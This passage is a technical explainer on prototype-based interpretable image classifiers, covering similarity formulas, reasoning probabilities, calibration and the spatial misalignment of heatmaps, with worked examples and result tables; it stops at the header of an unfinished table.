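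Gaussian prototypes also allow for variation, by giving each prototype an average and a spread. With a wider spread in one direction, the features can differ more in that direction before the similarity drops. The similarity is the Gaussian's probability density, which is not a probability and can take any positive value. In a space with 128 features, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction has a peak density of about $10^{-51}$. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the peak is about $10^{77}$. Both need rescaling to be shown on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

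HyperPG, which Li and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to directions. Its name is short for prototypical Gaussians on the hypersphere, the hypersphere being the surface on which all vectors of length 1 lie. Each prototype has a direction $\alpha$, called the anchor, as well as a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The model computes the cosine between the image features and the anchor, and then the density of that cosine under a Gaussian cut off at −1 and 1:

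$$s(z) = \frac{\mathcal N(\cos(z,\alpha);\,\mu,\sigma)}{G(1) - G(-1)}.$$

$\mathcal N$ is the ordinary Gaussian density and $G$ is its cumulative distribution, so the denominator compensates for the parts of the density that were cut off. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the similarity peaks at about 8 in the direction of the anchor. It is 4.8 at a cosine of 0.9 and practically 0 at 0.5.

With $\mu = 0.5$, the similarity is highest for features at 60 degrees to the anchor, which form a ring around it. Features that point exactly along the anchor score about 0.00001, so HyperPG does not meet CBC's requirement that identical features score 1. Two heatmap cells can be equally hot even though their features lie on opposite sides of the ring, 120 degrees apart, so a single example patch would be a poor guide to what the prototype matches.

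Li and colleagues point out that matching such a ring would take infinitely many ordinary prototypes. With $\mu = 1$, HyperPG ranks features in the same order as the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the standard counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. Li and colleagues claim that the two are the same, but HyperPG's logarithm falls with the square of $1 - \cos$, while the logarithm of the von Mises–Fisher distribution falls linearly with $1 - \cos$.

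### How the measures compare in experiments

*HyperPG*, a later workshop paper by Li, Rudolf and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison. They kept ProtoPNet's architecture and changed only the prototype formula. They trained each model on the 200 bird species with three random seeds, using both ProtoPNet's own training procedure, which has several carefully tuned stages, and a simple one with a single optimiser and a constant learning rate. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent for three standard feature extractors. The first row is an ordinary classifier without prototypes.

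| Formula | ResNet-50, full | DenseNet-121, full | ResNet-50, simple | DenseNet-121, simple | Vision transformer, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prototypes | 79.2 | 75.5 | 79.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| ProtoPNet's formula | 73.9 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 23.4 |
| Gaussian | 6.4 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 4.2 |
| Cosine | 78.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| HyperPG | 77.8 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 72.9 |

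Cosine prototypes did best with the full training procedure, and HyperPG did best among the prototype models with the simple one. The paper states that cosine prototypes beat the ordinary classifier, which is true for DenseNet-121 but not for ResNet-50. With simple training on photographs of cars and flowers, cosine and HyperPG performed similarly, better than the other two prototype formulas but worse than the ordinary classifier.

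The results for ProtoPNet's formula are less certain than they look in the table. It reached only 36.2% on cars and 15.0% on flowers in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, but 75.4% and 70.7% in the workshop paper. The figures for the other formulas on these two datasets are the same in both papers, so much of the disadvantage of ProtoPNet's formula seems to depend on the details of training.

Li and colleagues also compared heatmaps and found that, with convolutional extractors, all the formulas highlighted similar regions of the test image, but the training patches closest to the prototypes differed. This fits the arithmetic above, since formulas that produce different contrast often give the same position the best score. However, they judged a small number of pictures by eye and did not measure how much the maps overlapped.

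Accuracy is not much help in choosing the right contrast, because a classifier can do equally well whether the map's background is faintly warm or completely cold. Li and colleagues replaced HyperPG's Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which falls off more slowly, and found no significant difference in accuracy on the birds. But with a width of 0.2 and the peak at the anchor, features at right angles to the anchor get about 4% of the peak value under the Cauchy distribution and less than 0.001% under the Gaussian.

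### Setting the temperature

In a CBC with exponential detection probabilities, the temperature has to suit the typical distances in the data. If it is far too high, every patch matches every component and the maps are red throughout. If it is far too low, nothing matches and the components also stop learning. The slope of $\exp(-d/\sigma)$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

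and training uses this slope to decide how to move a component. At a distance of 5 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the exponential is about $10^{-22}$, so the component receives practically no signal.

Saralajew and colleagues therefore choose the starting temperature from the spread of distances between data points. They add the standard deviation of these distances to their mean and set $\sigma$ so that a pair this far apart gets a small probability $p_0$, such as 0.01:

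$$\sigma = -\frac{\text{mean} + \text{standard deviation}}{\ln p_0}.$$

Suppose the distances have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then $\sigma = 9.2 / 4.6 = 2$. A typical pair, at distance 8, starts with a detection probability of 0.02, and a pair at distance 4 starts with 0.14. Most of the map is blue at first, but the slopes are large enough for training to work.

Plain and squared distances need different temperatures because their scales differ. For the digit models, the training settings list a single starting temperature, $\sigma = 58$. Two images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart in plain distance, so at this temperature no detection probability could start below 0.62. If the researchers also used 58 for plain distances, that may partly explain why those models did worse. They attribute the worse results to components that diverged during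 training, but acknowledge that their way of choosing the temperature might be too simple.

Training can also make a good starting temperature unusable. When each component had its own trainable temperature, the temperatures sometimes became so small that the components stopped learning before reaching a useful position. The same happened with exponentials on top of a deep feature extractor, which made it impossible to train these models reliably.

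A component with a collapsed temperature has a blue heatmap on almost every image, which can be mistaken for the part being absent. The component's highest detection probability over the whole training set helps to distinguish a collapsed temperature from an absent part. If that maximum is close to 0, the blue map probably reflects the temperature more than the image.

Separate temperatures also make it harder to compare components. At a distance of 2, a component with $\sigma = 1$ has a detection probability of 0.14 and one with $\sigma = 4$ has 0.61. The second heatmap shows a much higher value, although both matches are equally close in feature space. Sharing one temperature avoids this, and in the digit experiments with squared distances it lowered the CBC's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

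### Is a detection probability really a probability?

CBC treats a component's detection probability as the probability that the component is present, and one minus that value as the probability that it is absent. The probabilities for different components need not add up to 1, because an image can contain several parts.

A probability should also indicate how often an event occurs. Forecasters call a score calibrated if, among all cases with a score of 0.8, the event happens in about 80%. CBC's training doesn't ensure this, because the training data contain class labels but no record of which parts are present, and the loss depends only on the class scores. The loss is zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by a set margin.

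Detection probabilities can differ greatly from real frequencies. Suppose that images of class A always contain a loop, images of class B never do, and the model has one component for the loop. It uses the detection probability $P$ as the score for A and $1-P$ as the score for B. With the margin of 0.3 that Saralajew and colleagues used for digits, the loss for an image of class A is zero once $P - (1-P) \ge 0.3$, or $P \ge 0.65$. A model that gives every loop a detection probability of 0.65 therefore has zero loss on the images of class A, and training on them won't raise the probability further, although 100% of them contain a loop. For photographs they used a margin of 0.025, which $P = 0.52$ would satisfy.

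The choice of formula has the same effect. A patch at squared distance 1 has a detection probability of 0.37 or 0.78 depending on the temperature, although the part is equally likely to be there in both cases. Max pooling also normally underestimates the probability that the part is somewhere in the image, even when the cell values are calibrated. If all 36 cells of a map had a calibrated value of 0.1 and were independent, that probability would be $1 - 0.9^{36}$, or about 98%, but the maximum would still be 0.1. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so the true probability would be lower than 98%.

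A calibration test would need people to mark where a part is present in images the model has not seen. They would first have to agree on what the component stands for, and they should mark the images without seeing the heatmaps, which could influence their answers. The researchers could then group the cells by detection probability and compare each group's probability with the share of its cells that contain the part. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the cells with values around 0.8 should contain it. With 200 independent cells in that group, the share would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the test needs many annotated images for each component, including enough without the part.

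The result would hold only for images in which the part is about as common as in the test set. If the values were wrong, a curve fitted to the annotated cells could convert them into frequencies. This would also work for ProtoPNet's scores. As long as the curve always rises, it would change the heatmap's colours but not the order of its cells. Components for which nobody can name a part could not be tested this way.

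## How do detection maps turn into evidence for a class?

The same match can count for one class and against another, so the classifier needs a second set of learned numbers that link each component to each class. In a CBC, these are the reasoning probabilities. Multiplying the detection maps by them gives heatmaps of the evidence for and against a class.

### Three kinds of reasoning

For every class $c$ and component $k$, the CBC of 2019 learns three probabilities that add up to 1:

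- Positive reasoning, $r^+_{c,k}$, is the probability that the component matters for the class and must be present.
- Negative reasoning, $r^-_{c,k}$, is the probability that it matters and must be absent.
- Indefinite reasoning, $r^0_{c,k}$, is the probability that it does not matter.

Saralajew and colleagues believed their model was the first to represent optional parts explicitly. Without indefinite reasoning, the model would have to count the optional serif of a 1 as evidence for or against the digit.

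One experiment shows how a CBC uses negative reasoning. The CBC had only nine full-size components for the ten digits. It learned to recognise nine of the digits mainly by the presence of one component each, which left none for the 1. It recognises a 1 mostly by the absence of the component that looks like an 8, with weak support from four others. This choice is sensible because an 8 consists entirely of curves and has the most white pixels of any digit, while a 1 has no curves and the fewest white pixels.

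### From the probability tree to a score

The class score comes from a probability tree. Starting from a class, the tree branches into the components, each with probability $P(k)$. It then branches on whether the component matters for the class, whether it must be present or absent, and whether the model detects it. The last branch has the detection probability $d_k$. Each component therefore has five possible paths:

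| Path | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Required and detected | $P(k)\, r^+_{c,k}\, d_k$ | for the class |
| Required but missing | $P(k)\, r^+_{c,k}\, (1-d_k)$ | against the class |
| Forbidden and absent | $P(k)\, r^-_{c,k}\, (1-d_k)$ | for the class |
| Forbidden but detected | $P(k)\, r^-_{c,k}\, d_k$ | against the class |
| Irrelevant | $P(k)\, r^0_{c,k}$ | none |

The two paths that count for the class make up the agreement between the image and the class, and the two that count against it make up the disagreement. The score is the probability of agreement, given that the component matters. To calculate it, one adds up the agreement over all components and divides by the total probability of the four relevant paths. All components have the same $P(k)$, so it cancels:

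$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \left[\, r^+_{c,k}\, d_k + r^-_{c,k}\,(1-d_k) \,\right]}{\sum_k \left( r^+_{c,k} + r^-_{c,k} \right)}.$$

The disagreement is $1 - p_c(x)$. The scores of different classes don't have to add up to 1, because an image can fit two classes at once.

Suppose a model has three components: a corner, a horizontal bar and a diagonal. In one cell of an image, their detection probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. For class 4, $r^+ = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.1)$ and $r^- = (0.1,\ 0.7,\ 0.1)$. The table shows the products.

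| Component | Required and detected | Required but missing | Forbidden and absent | Forbidden but detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Bar | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Diagonal | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 1.80 |
| Sum divided by 1.80 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1 |

The agreement is (0.78 + 0.61) / 1.80 = 1.39 / 1.80 = 0.77, and the disagreement is 0.23.

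The bar's detection heatmap is cold, but the bar still contributes 0.56 / 1.80 = 0.31 of the score. If its detection probability rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the score would fall from 0.77 to 0.50. A cold area on a detection heatmap can therefore be evidence for the class.

The diagonal's detection value is three times the bar's, but that value does not affect the score. The diagonal's $r^+$ and $r^-$ are equal, so it adds 0.1 to the numerator whether it is present or not.

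### Four maps for each class

A model that keeps the grid repeats this calculation in every cell, which gives four heatmaps for a class, one for each relevant path. The four values in each cell add up to 1, so the two agreement maps together are bright exactly where the two disagreement maps together are dark. The forbidden-and-absent map can be confusing at first because it can be bright where the image is empty.

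An empty cell can earn a class a lot of credit. If the model detected none of the three components above, the score for the 4 would still be 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.50, all of it from absence. Rearranging the formula shows where this credit comes from:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k r^-_{c,k} + \sum_k \left( r^+_{c,k} - r^-_{c,k} \right) d_k}{\sum_k \left( r^+_{c,k} + r^-_{c,k} \right)}.$$

The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the detection probabilities, with negative weights for components that should be absent. An ordinary linear classifier with a negative weight for the bar would react to a bar in the same way. Saralajew and colleagues point out that "negative reasoning" in ProtoPNet also works this way, in that the presence of a prototype lowers the score. CBC instead counts the absence of the component as a gain. The 0.31 from the missing bar therefore depends partly on this way of counting,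 but the drop from 0.77 to 0.50 when a bar appears does not.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A CBC's class score meets this definition when $r^-$ is greater than $r^+$. This holds for the bar but not for the diagonal, although the diagonal also has an entry in the forbidden-and-absent column.

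Hesse and colleagues also explain why the usual attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to an answer, miss evidence from absent features: the maps can only highlight what is in the image. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, but a photograph of a setter has no such snout to highlight. They therefore compute the map for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout gets a negative value. They tested the idea on a small hand-built network whose output rises with motion to the right and falls with motion to the left. Standard methods revealed only the first effect, while theirs revealed both. A CBC doesn't need this step because its formula explicitly lists absent components.

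In the ImageNet CBC, absence accounts for most of the score. Of the 5,000 components, a class had on average 5.2 with $r^+$ above 0.75 and about 2,782 with $r^-$ above 0.75. Those 2,782 components add at least 2,086 to the denominator, so the strongly positive ones can supply at most about 0.25% of the score. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the model first sorts images roughly by what is absent and then refines the answer by what is present.

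The small number of positive components may partly reflect how training began. The researchers cut five components from images of each class and gave them a starting $r^+$ of at least 0.75 for that class. Training did change some of these links, and one of the dalmatian's five most positive components was cut from an image of an English setter. In any case, a gallery of a class's most positive components illustrates only a tiny share of its score.

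### Pixel weights and reconstructions

The digit model with a 7 by 7 grid has separate reasoning probabilities for each cell, so it can require a stroke in one place and forbid it in another. It computes a score $p_{c,i}$ for each cell $i$ and takes a weighted average,

$$p_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{49} \alpha_{c,i}\; p_{c,i}(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{49} \alpha_{c,i} = 1.$$

The pixel weights $\alpha_{c,i}$ set how much each cell counts for the class. Multiplying an agreement or disagreement map by them shows which warm cells affect the result. A cell with a weight of 0 contributes nothing, even if it is bright red.

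Each class also has two complete sets of reasoning probabilities, and the model uses whichever gives the higher score. This allows for two ways of writing a digit.

Reconstructions, which paint the components onto a black image, can also show each of the four paths separately. The reconstruction for required and detected components resembles the digit. The one for forbidden and absent components shows strokes that should not be in the digit.

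Both kinds of picture can also show what the model has learned about a class, without any input image. To produce them, Saralajew and colleagues replace the detection probabilities with ideal values, 1 for required components and 0 for forbidden ones. Comparing the resulting picture with the one for a real image shows where the image differs from the learned pattern.

### A 4 mistaken for a 9

Saralajew and colleagues used these maps to find out how small changes to an image can fool a model. They trained two versions of the digit model, one with learned pixel weights and one with all weights fixed at 1/49. Both were about 97.3% accurate. They then used the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping the wrong answer. The result looked like a 4 to a person, but each model classified it as a 9.

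The model with learned weights used only a few checks for each digit. Its pattern for a 4 was a corner on the left and no strokes at the top or bottom. Its pattern for a 9 was similar but required the top stroke. The original image fitted the pattern for a 4 perfectly, with a score of 1.

The attack made the image fit both classes by brightening only a few pixels where the top stroke of a 9 would be, which changed one cell of the detection grid. The maps for the 4 showed this cell as forbidden but detected, and the maps for the 9 showed it as required and detected.

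The model with uniform weights had learned complete digit shapes and checks such as the absence of a top stroke on a 4. It gave the original image a score of only about 0.8. The attack lowered the contrast by adding noise to the background. After the attack, the maps for the 4 showed the upper part of the digit as required but missing, and possible strokes at the top and bottom as forbidden but detected.

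The pixel weights help explain why the attacks differ. With uniform weights, a single cell can change the score by at most 1/49, or about 0.02, so an attack has to alter many cells. If learned weights were spread evenly over five cells, one cell could change the score by 0.2.

Neither design is clearly better. Uniform weights force the model to learn the whole digit but prevent it from ignoring regions that don't matter. They also give every class a fairly high score, because the patterns for different digits often overlap by about 50% on the coarse grid. Learned weights let the model ignore regions, but Saralajew and colleagues found that the model then oversimplified, since training rewards only correct answers.

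They also concluded that both models relied on fragile features and were highly sensitive to changes in the background. Both models had an accuracy of 97.3%, which revealed neither these weaknesses nor how differently the models recognised a 4. The maps showed the difference, but only for one attacked image per model. The maps also cannot show why the feature extractor turned faint noise into something like a stroke.

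### A fault in the score and its repair

In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues reported a fault in their original formula. Multiplying all of a class's $r^+$ and $r^-$ by 0.01 makes every component almost irrelevant, but the score stays the same because the numerator and the denominator both become 100 times smaller. In the cell above, the corner would have $r^+ = 0.008$ and $r^- = 0.001$, which makes it 99.1% irrelevant. The bar would be 99.3% irrelevant and the diagonal 99.8%. The score would be 0.0139 / 0.018, which is still 0.77.

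Similarly, a model can give a class a score of 1 even when it treats every component as almost entirely irrelevant. This contradicts the purpose of the design, since a score of 1 should mean that the model's reasoning is certain. The problem is visible only in $r^0$, because the agreement and disagreement maps use the reasoning probabilities after the division.

Saralajew and colleagues also attribute poor training to this fault, because many different settings give the same score. For example, they found that the original CBC on digits had learned several identical zeros but no specific components for 4, 5, 8 or 9. Its reasoning for these four digits was nearly the same, so its choice among them was close to a guess.

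The revised version, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, drops the question of whether a component matters. Instead, each class has a fixed budget of attention, which it divides among the components. The share for component $k$ is the class-wise prior $b_{c,k}$, and the shares add up to 1. A second number, $r_{c,k}$, is the probability that the component must be present rather than absent:

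$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{c,k} \left[\, r_{c,k}\, d_k + (1 - r_{c,k})(1 - d_k) \,\right], \qquad \sum_k b_{c,k} = 1.$$

A component that doesn't matter gets a share near 0. The shares must add up to 1, so multiplying them all by 0.01 is no longer possible.

In the example cell, the shares of the corner, bar and diagonal are 0.90 / 1.80 = 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11. Their probabilities of being required are 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, 0 and 0.5. The score is again 0.77.

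Any score the old formula can produce with given components can be translated this way, and the reverse also works, so the repair adds no new ways to classify an image. It removes the many equivalent descriptions of the same rule, and the revised model's higher accuracy on digits has to come from better training. The fault may plausibly have caused the earlier difficulties, but comparing final accuracies can't prove that it did.

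The revision also changes how uncertainty affects the score. If the model weighs presence and absence equally for every component, every $r_{c,k}$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5, whatever the image contains. A score of 1 requires certainty in both the reasoning and the detection for every component with a share.

### Why the hottest component need not decide the class

To score a class, PIP-Net multiplies each component's pooled score by a weight and adds up the products. The weights cannot be negative, but they have no upper limit and their total can differ between classes. In a PIP-Net trained on photographs of birds, Saralajew and colleagues found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a component that scores 0.5 adds about as much to the blue jay's score (7.1) as a component that scores 0.8 adds to the green jay's (7.0).

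In one example, PIP-Net classified a photograph of a fish crow as a common raven. The component that matched best was a patch of feathers, which correctly indicated a fish crow. A hooked beak, typical of ravens, matched less well but decided the answer because it had a larger weight. Someone who looked only at the warmest heatmap would have expected PIP-Net to answer "fish crow".

In another example, PIP-Net confused scarlet and summer tanagers, which have similar head colours but different wings. Both species share the head component, but it had a larger weight for the scarlet tanager. The researchers expect that the result would have been close to a tie if the weights for each class had added up to 1.

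The developers of a competing model chose these examples to illustrate a weakness, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how often. The difference in average weights is also hard to interpret without knowing how many components each class uses.

A fixed total keeps one class from having larger weights overall than another, but it doesn't make the hottest component decisive. In the worked example, the diagonal is much warmer than the bar and has no effect. In the CBC's own analysis of a fish crow, the largest single contribution to either species came from a component that the researchers could not interpret. It favoured the raven, but several other components outweighed it. The presence of smooth throat feathers counted for the crow and against the raven, because the raven class requires their absence.

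The absence of a component can also be evidence when that component belongs to the background. When the CBC identified a cardinal, part of the evidence was that the background contained no water, since the cardinals in the training photographs are usually away from the coast. This evidence helps on similar photographs, but the water would count against a cardinal beside a lake.

### Accuracy with and without negative reasoning

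To measure the value of negative reasoning, Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBC that could use only positive reasoning. The table gives accuracies in per cent for photographs of birds (the CUB dataset), cars and pets. The first three models all use ConvNeXt-tiny as their extractor.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| CBC, positive reasoning only | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
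| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| CBC with ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

Without negative reasoning, accuracy on birds drops from 87.8% to 28.6%. A thought experiment by Saralajew and colleagues suggests why. Suppose species A and B share four features, and A has a fifth that B lacks. If each class spreads its weight evenly over the features it requires, a bird of species A scores 5/5 for A and 4/4 for B, so the two classes tie. With negative reasoning, B can also require the absence of the fifth feature. The bird then scores 5/5 for A and 4/5 for B.

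The researchers attribute the CBC's advantage to negative reasoning, but PIP-Net, also in the table, reaches 84.3% on birds using only positive evidence. Its main difference from the positive-only CBC is that its weights don't have to add up to 1, so in the thought experiment it could break the tie by giving A a larger total weight. Positive evidence is therefore enough for good accuracy when the total weight isn't fixed, and negative reasoning seems to make up for the accuracy lost when it is.

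The CBC with ResNet-50 reaches 83.3% on birds, even though the researchers observed that it rarely uses negative reasoning. The comparison isn't exact because this model has a different extractor and more components, but the 28.6% may partly reflect training that went badly under the restriction, and not only the value of the missing evidence.

The shallow digit models show a smaller gap in the same direction. A version with only positive reasoning reached 77.3%, against the CBC's 87.4%, though the researchers trained the two with different loss functions. A network whose weights could take any value, including negative ones, did better than both, at 92.2%, but its weights can't be read as probabilities that a component must be present or absent.

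## Does a hot spot show which pixels the component responded to?

A hot spot on a detection heatmap shows which cell of the detection map matched the component best, because the model scores every cell and the heatmap is hottest where the score is highest. Concluding that the pixels under the spot caused the match requires more evidence, because enlarging the map uses only the cell's place in the grid and ignores which pixels can influence the cell and how strongly.

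### Displacement from enlarging

For the 2019 patch model for digits, one can work out the error exactly. Its grid has 7 by 7 pooled values, each of which depends on 9 by 9 pixels. Number the cells in a row from 0 to 6 and the pixels from 0 to 27. The pooling window moves three pixels at a time and the model adds no padding, so cell $i$ depends on pixels $3i$ to $3i+8$, with their centre at $3i+4$. Stretching 7 cells to 28 pixels gives each cell a strip from $4i$ to $4i+3$, with its centre at $4i+1.5$. The painted centre is therefore off by

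$$(4i+1.5)-(3i+4) = i-2.5 \text{ pixels.}$$

| Cell | Pixels it depends on | Pixels painted | Displacement of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–8 | 0–3 | 2.5 to the left |
| 2 | 6–14 | 8–11 | 0.5 to the left |
| 3 | 9–17 | 12–15 | 0.5 to the right |
| 6 | 18–26 | 24–27 | 3.5 to the right |

The same happens vertically, so enlarging the heatmap pushes hot spots away from the middle of the image. Strokes in MNIST are a few pixels wide, so near the edge a hot spot can end up beside the stroke that produced it. The heatmaps that Saralajew and colleagues published for this model presumably show this shift, though it is small in the middle, where most of the digit is.

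Stretching the unpooled map of 22 by 22 cells causes an error of up to 2.9 pixels in each direction. The map doesn't need stretching, because adding a blank border three pixels wide makes it 28 by 28 and puts every score at the centre of its 7-pixel window.

Deep extractors pad their layers, which affects where their receptive fields are centred. In VGG networks, an older family of convolutional extractors, each cell's receptive field is centred exactly where the cell appears in the enlarged heatmap. In the common PyTorch version of ResNet-50, it is centred 15.5 pixels further up and to the left, which is about half a cell. But in these networks the size of the receptive fields matters more than their centres.

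### What a cell depends on

The pixels in a receptive field don't all have the same influence on the cell. Suppose the digit model's two layers have filters of 5 by 5 and 3 by 3. The central pixel of the 7 by 7 window is connected to the output through nine paths, and a corner pixel through one. If the weights are similar in size, the pixels at the centre have the most influence. The effective receptive field is the part of the field with noticeable influence.

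In deep networks, a cell's full receptive field is often the whole image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports the mean receptive field, the average share of the image's pixels that a cell depends on. It was 100% for most extractors in earlier work on prototypical parts. Among ProtoPNet's extractors, VGG19 had the lowest value, about 70%. The paper therefore questions whether a box around the hottest 5% of an enlarged map can represent the pixels that produced a match.

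Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a tiny network to prove that enlarging a network's output to the size of the image can highlight the wrong place. Their image has 3 by 3 pixels and is black except for the top left pixel. It passes through two convolutional layers, each of which moves the bright spot down and to the right, because its filter only copies the value diagonally up and to the left of each position. The last layer skips every other position, so the output has 2 by 2 cells, and only the bottom right cell is bright. Enlarging this output highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect. The proof shows that enlarging isn't guaranteed to highlight the right place for every convolutional network, but it doesn't show that trained networks shift features this much.

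Vision transformers cut the image into patches, and in every layer a mechanism called attention can combine each patch's features with those of all the others. After one such layer, a cell's receptive field can cover the whole image, and how much the cell draws from each place varies from image to image. Each patch's own features also pass to the next layer, which makes a cell more likely to reflect the matching part of the image but doesn't guarantee it.

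The experiments below date from 2021 to 2023 and all used convolutional extractors. Their numbers do not apply to transformers such as DINOv2, a popular extractor trained without labels. But the general problem remains, and Elhadri and colleagues list spatial misalignment among the open challenges in their survey of work up to 2025.

### Changing the pixels outside the hot area

If only the pixels in the hot area mattered, changing the rest of the image would not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), using photographs of 200 bird species. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients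 to lower that prototype's score as much as possible.

The table shows the results, in percent, for four models with a ResNet-34 extractor, before and after the researchers retrained them with a remedy for misalignment. Box change ranges from 0%, when the box stays in place, to 100%, when the old and new boxes don't overlap. TesNet is a relative of ProtoPNet that projects features onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances.

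| Model | Change in the box | Drop in the highest score | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy on changed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
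| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could lower the score by almost a quarter. This shows that those pixels can influence the match, but not that they had much influence in the original photograph, because a gradient search finds unusually effective changes. Sacha and colleagues chose this method because it can reveal a dependence without altering the photograph much.

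The drops in score are also hard to compare between models. ProtoPNet's logarithm has a very sharp peak, so a small shift in the features lowers its score more than it lowers ProtoTree's, which uses an exponential of the squared distance. ProtoTree's highest score fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12 points. The drop in accuracy doesn't reliably measure one heatmap's location either, because the changes cover most of the photograph and can affect every other prototype.

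With VGG16 in place of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's highest score fell by only 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues think VGG's narrower receptive field is the likely reason. That explanation fits the geometry, though the two extractors also differ in other ways.

Their remedy changes the model but keeps the usual way of drawing the map. During training, each photograph goes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's hot area masked. An extra loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The researchers also cover random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. The second pass increases training time by 40% on average.

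For ProtoPNet, the random rectangles alone reduced the drop in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on the original photographs to 78.6%. For TesNet, they gave the best overall result without the extra loss. Giving the loss too much weight can lower accuracy. At the highest weight, combined with the rectangles, ProtoTree's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 72.4%.

The remedy assumes that a part can be recognised without its surroundings, and that the network's response to a mostly blank image is informative. It also can't correct the heatmaps of an already trained model.

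### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) replaces the enlarged map without changing the trained model. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) developed it for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that*. PRP starts with a prototype's score, called its relevance, and works back layer by layer, dividing the score among each layer's values until it reaches the pixels.

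1. The best-matching cell receives the whole score, because max pooling ignored the other cells.
2. The cell's relevance goes to its feature channels, the separate numbers stored in the cell. If $\delta_c$ is the squared difference between image and prototype in channel $c$, that channel's share is

$$\frac{1/(\delta_c+\varepsilon)}{\sum_k 1/(\delta_k+\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The channels that match most closely receive the most relevance.

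3. In each layer of the extractor, a neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Negative contributions receive nothing. At the last step, a separate rule takes the possible range of pixel values into account.

Suppose the best cell has a score of 3.9 and three channels with squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the weights are 100, 25 and 5, and the channels receive relevance of 3.0, 0.75 and 0.15. If three neurons contributed 2, 1 and −1 to the first channel, they receive 2, 1 and 0 of its 3.0.

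Gautam and colleagues tested whether such maps reveal a planted shortcut. They trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on traffic signs, after adding a yellow square to every stop sign in the training set. The model recognised 100% of the test stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square. None of the enlarged maps clearly highlighted the square, but two of the ten prototypes seemed to involve it.

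Removing these two prototypes reduced accuracy on the signs with the square to 21.6%. Retraining only the last layer, which weights the prototypes, raised it again to 88.8%, so the other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square. This evidence doesn't depend on any heatmap. In a second model, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the PRP maps of all ten prototypes highlighted the square to some degree, while the enlarged maps suggested that only two did.

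PRP assumes that a close match in a channel is the reason for the score, even if both values are close to zero and the channel contains little information. After training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the features of its nearest training patch. On that patch's photograph, the difference in every channel is then zero, so every channel gets the same share, whatever it encodes. Because PRP drops negative contributions, its map can't show pixels that weakened the match. The extractor rules are for convolutional networks, so a transformer would need different ones.

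### Deleting the hottest pixels

If a map shows which pixels caused a match, removing those pixels should lower the similarity score. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) applied this test to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They blackened the highest-ranked pixels in each map, in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%. After each step, they recomputed the similarity in the cell that had originally matched best and divided it by the original similarity.

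The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained on test photographs, so lower is better. SmoothGrads averages the gradients of the score over several noisy copies of the image. The random baseline comes from the shorter *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, which swaps the numerator and denominator in its printed formula for the ratio but not in its reported values.

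| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
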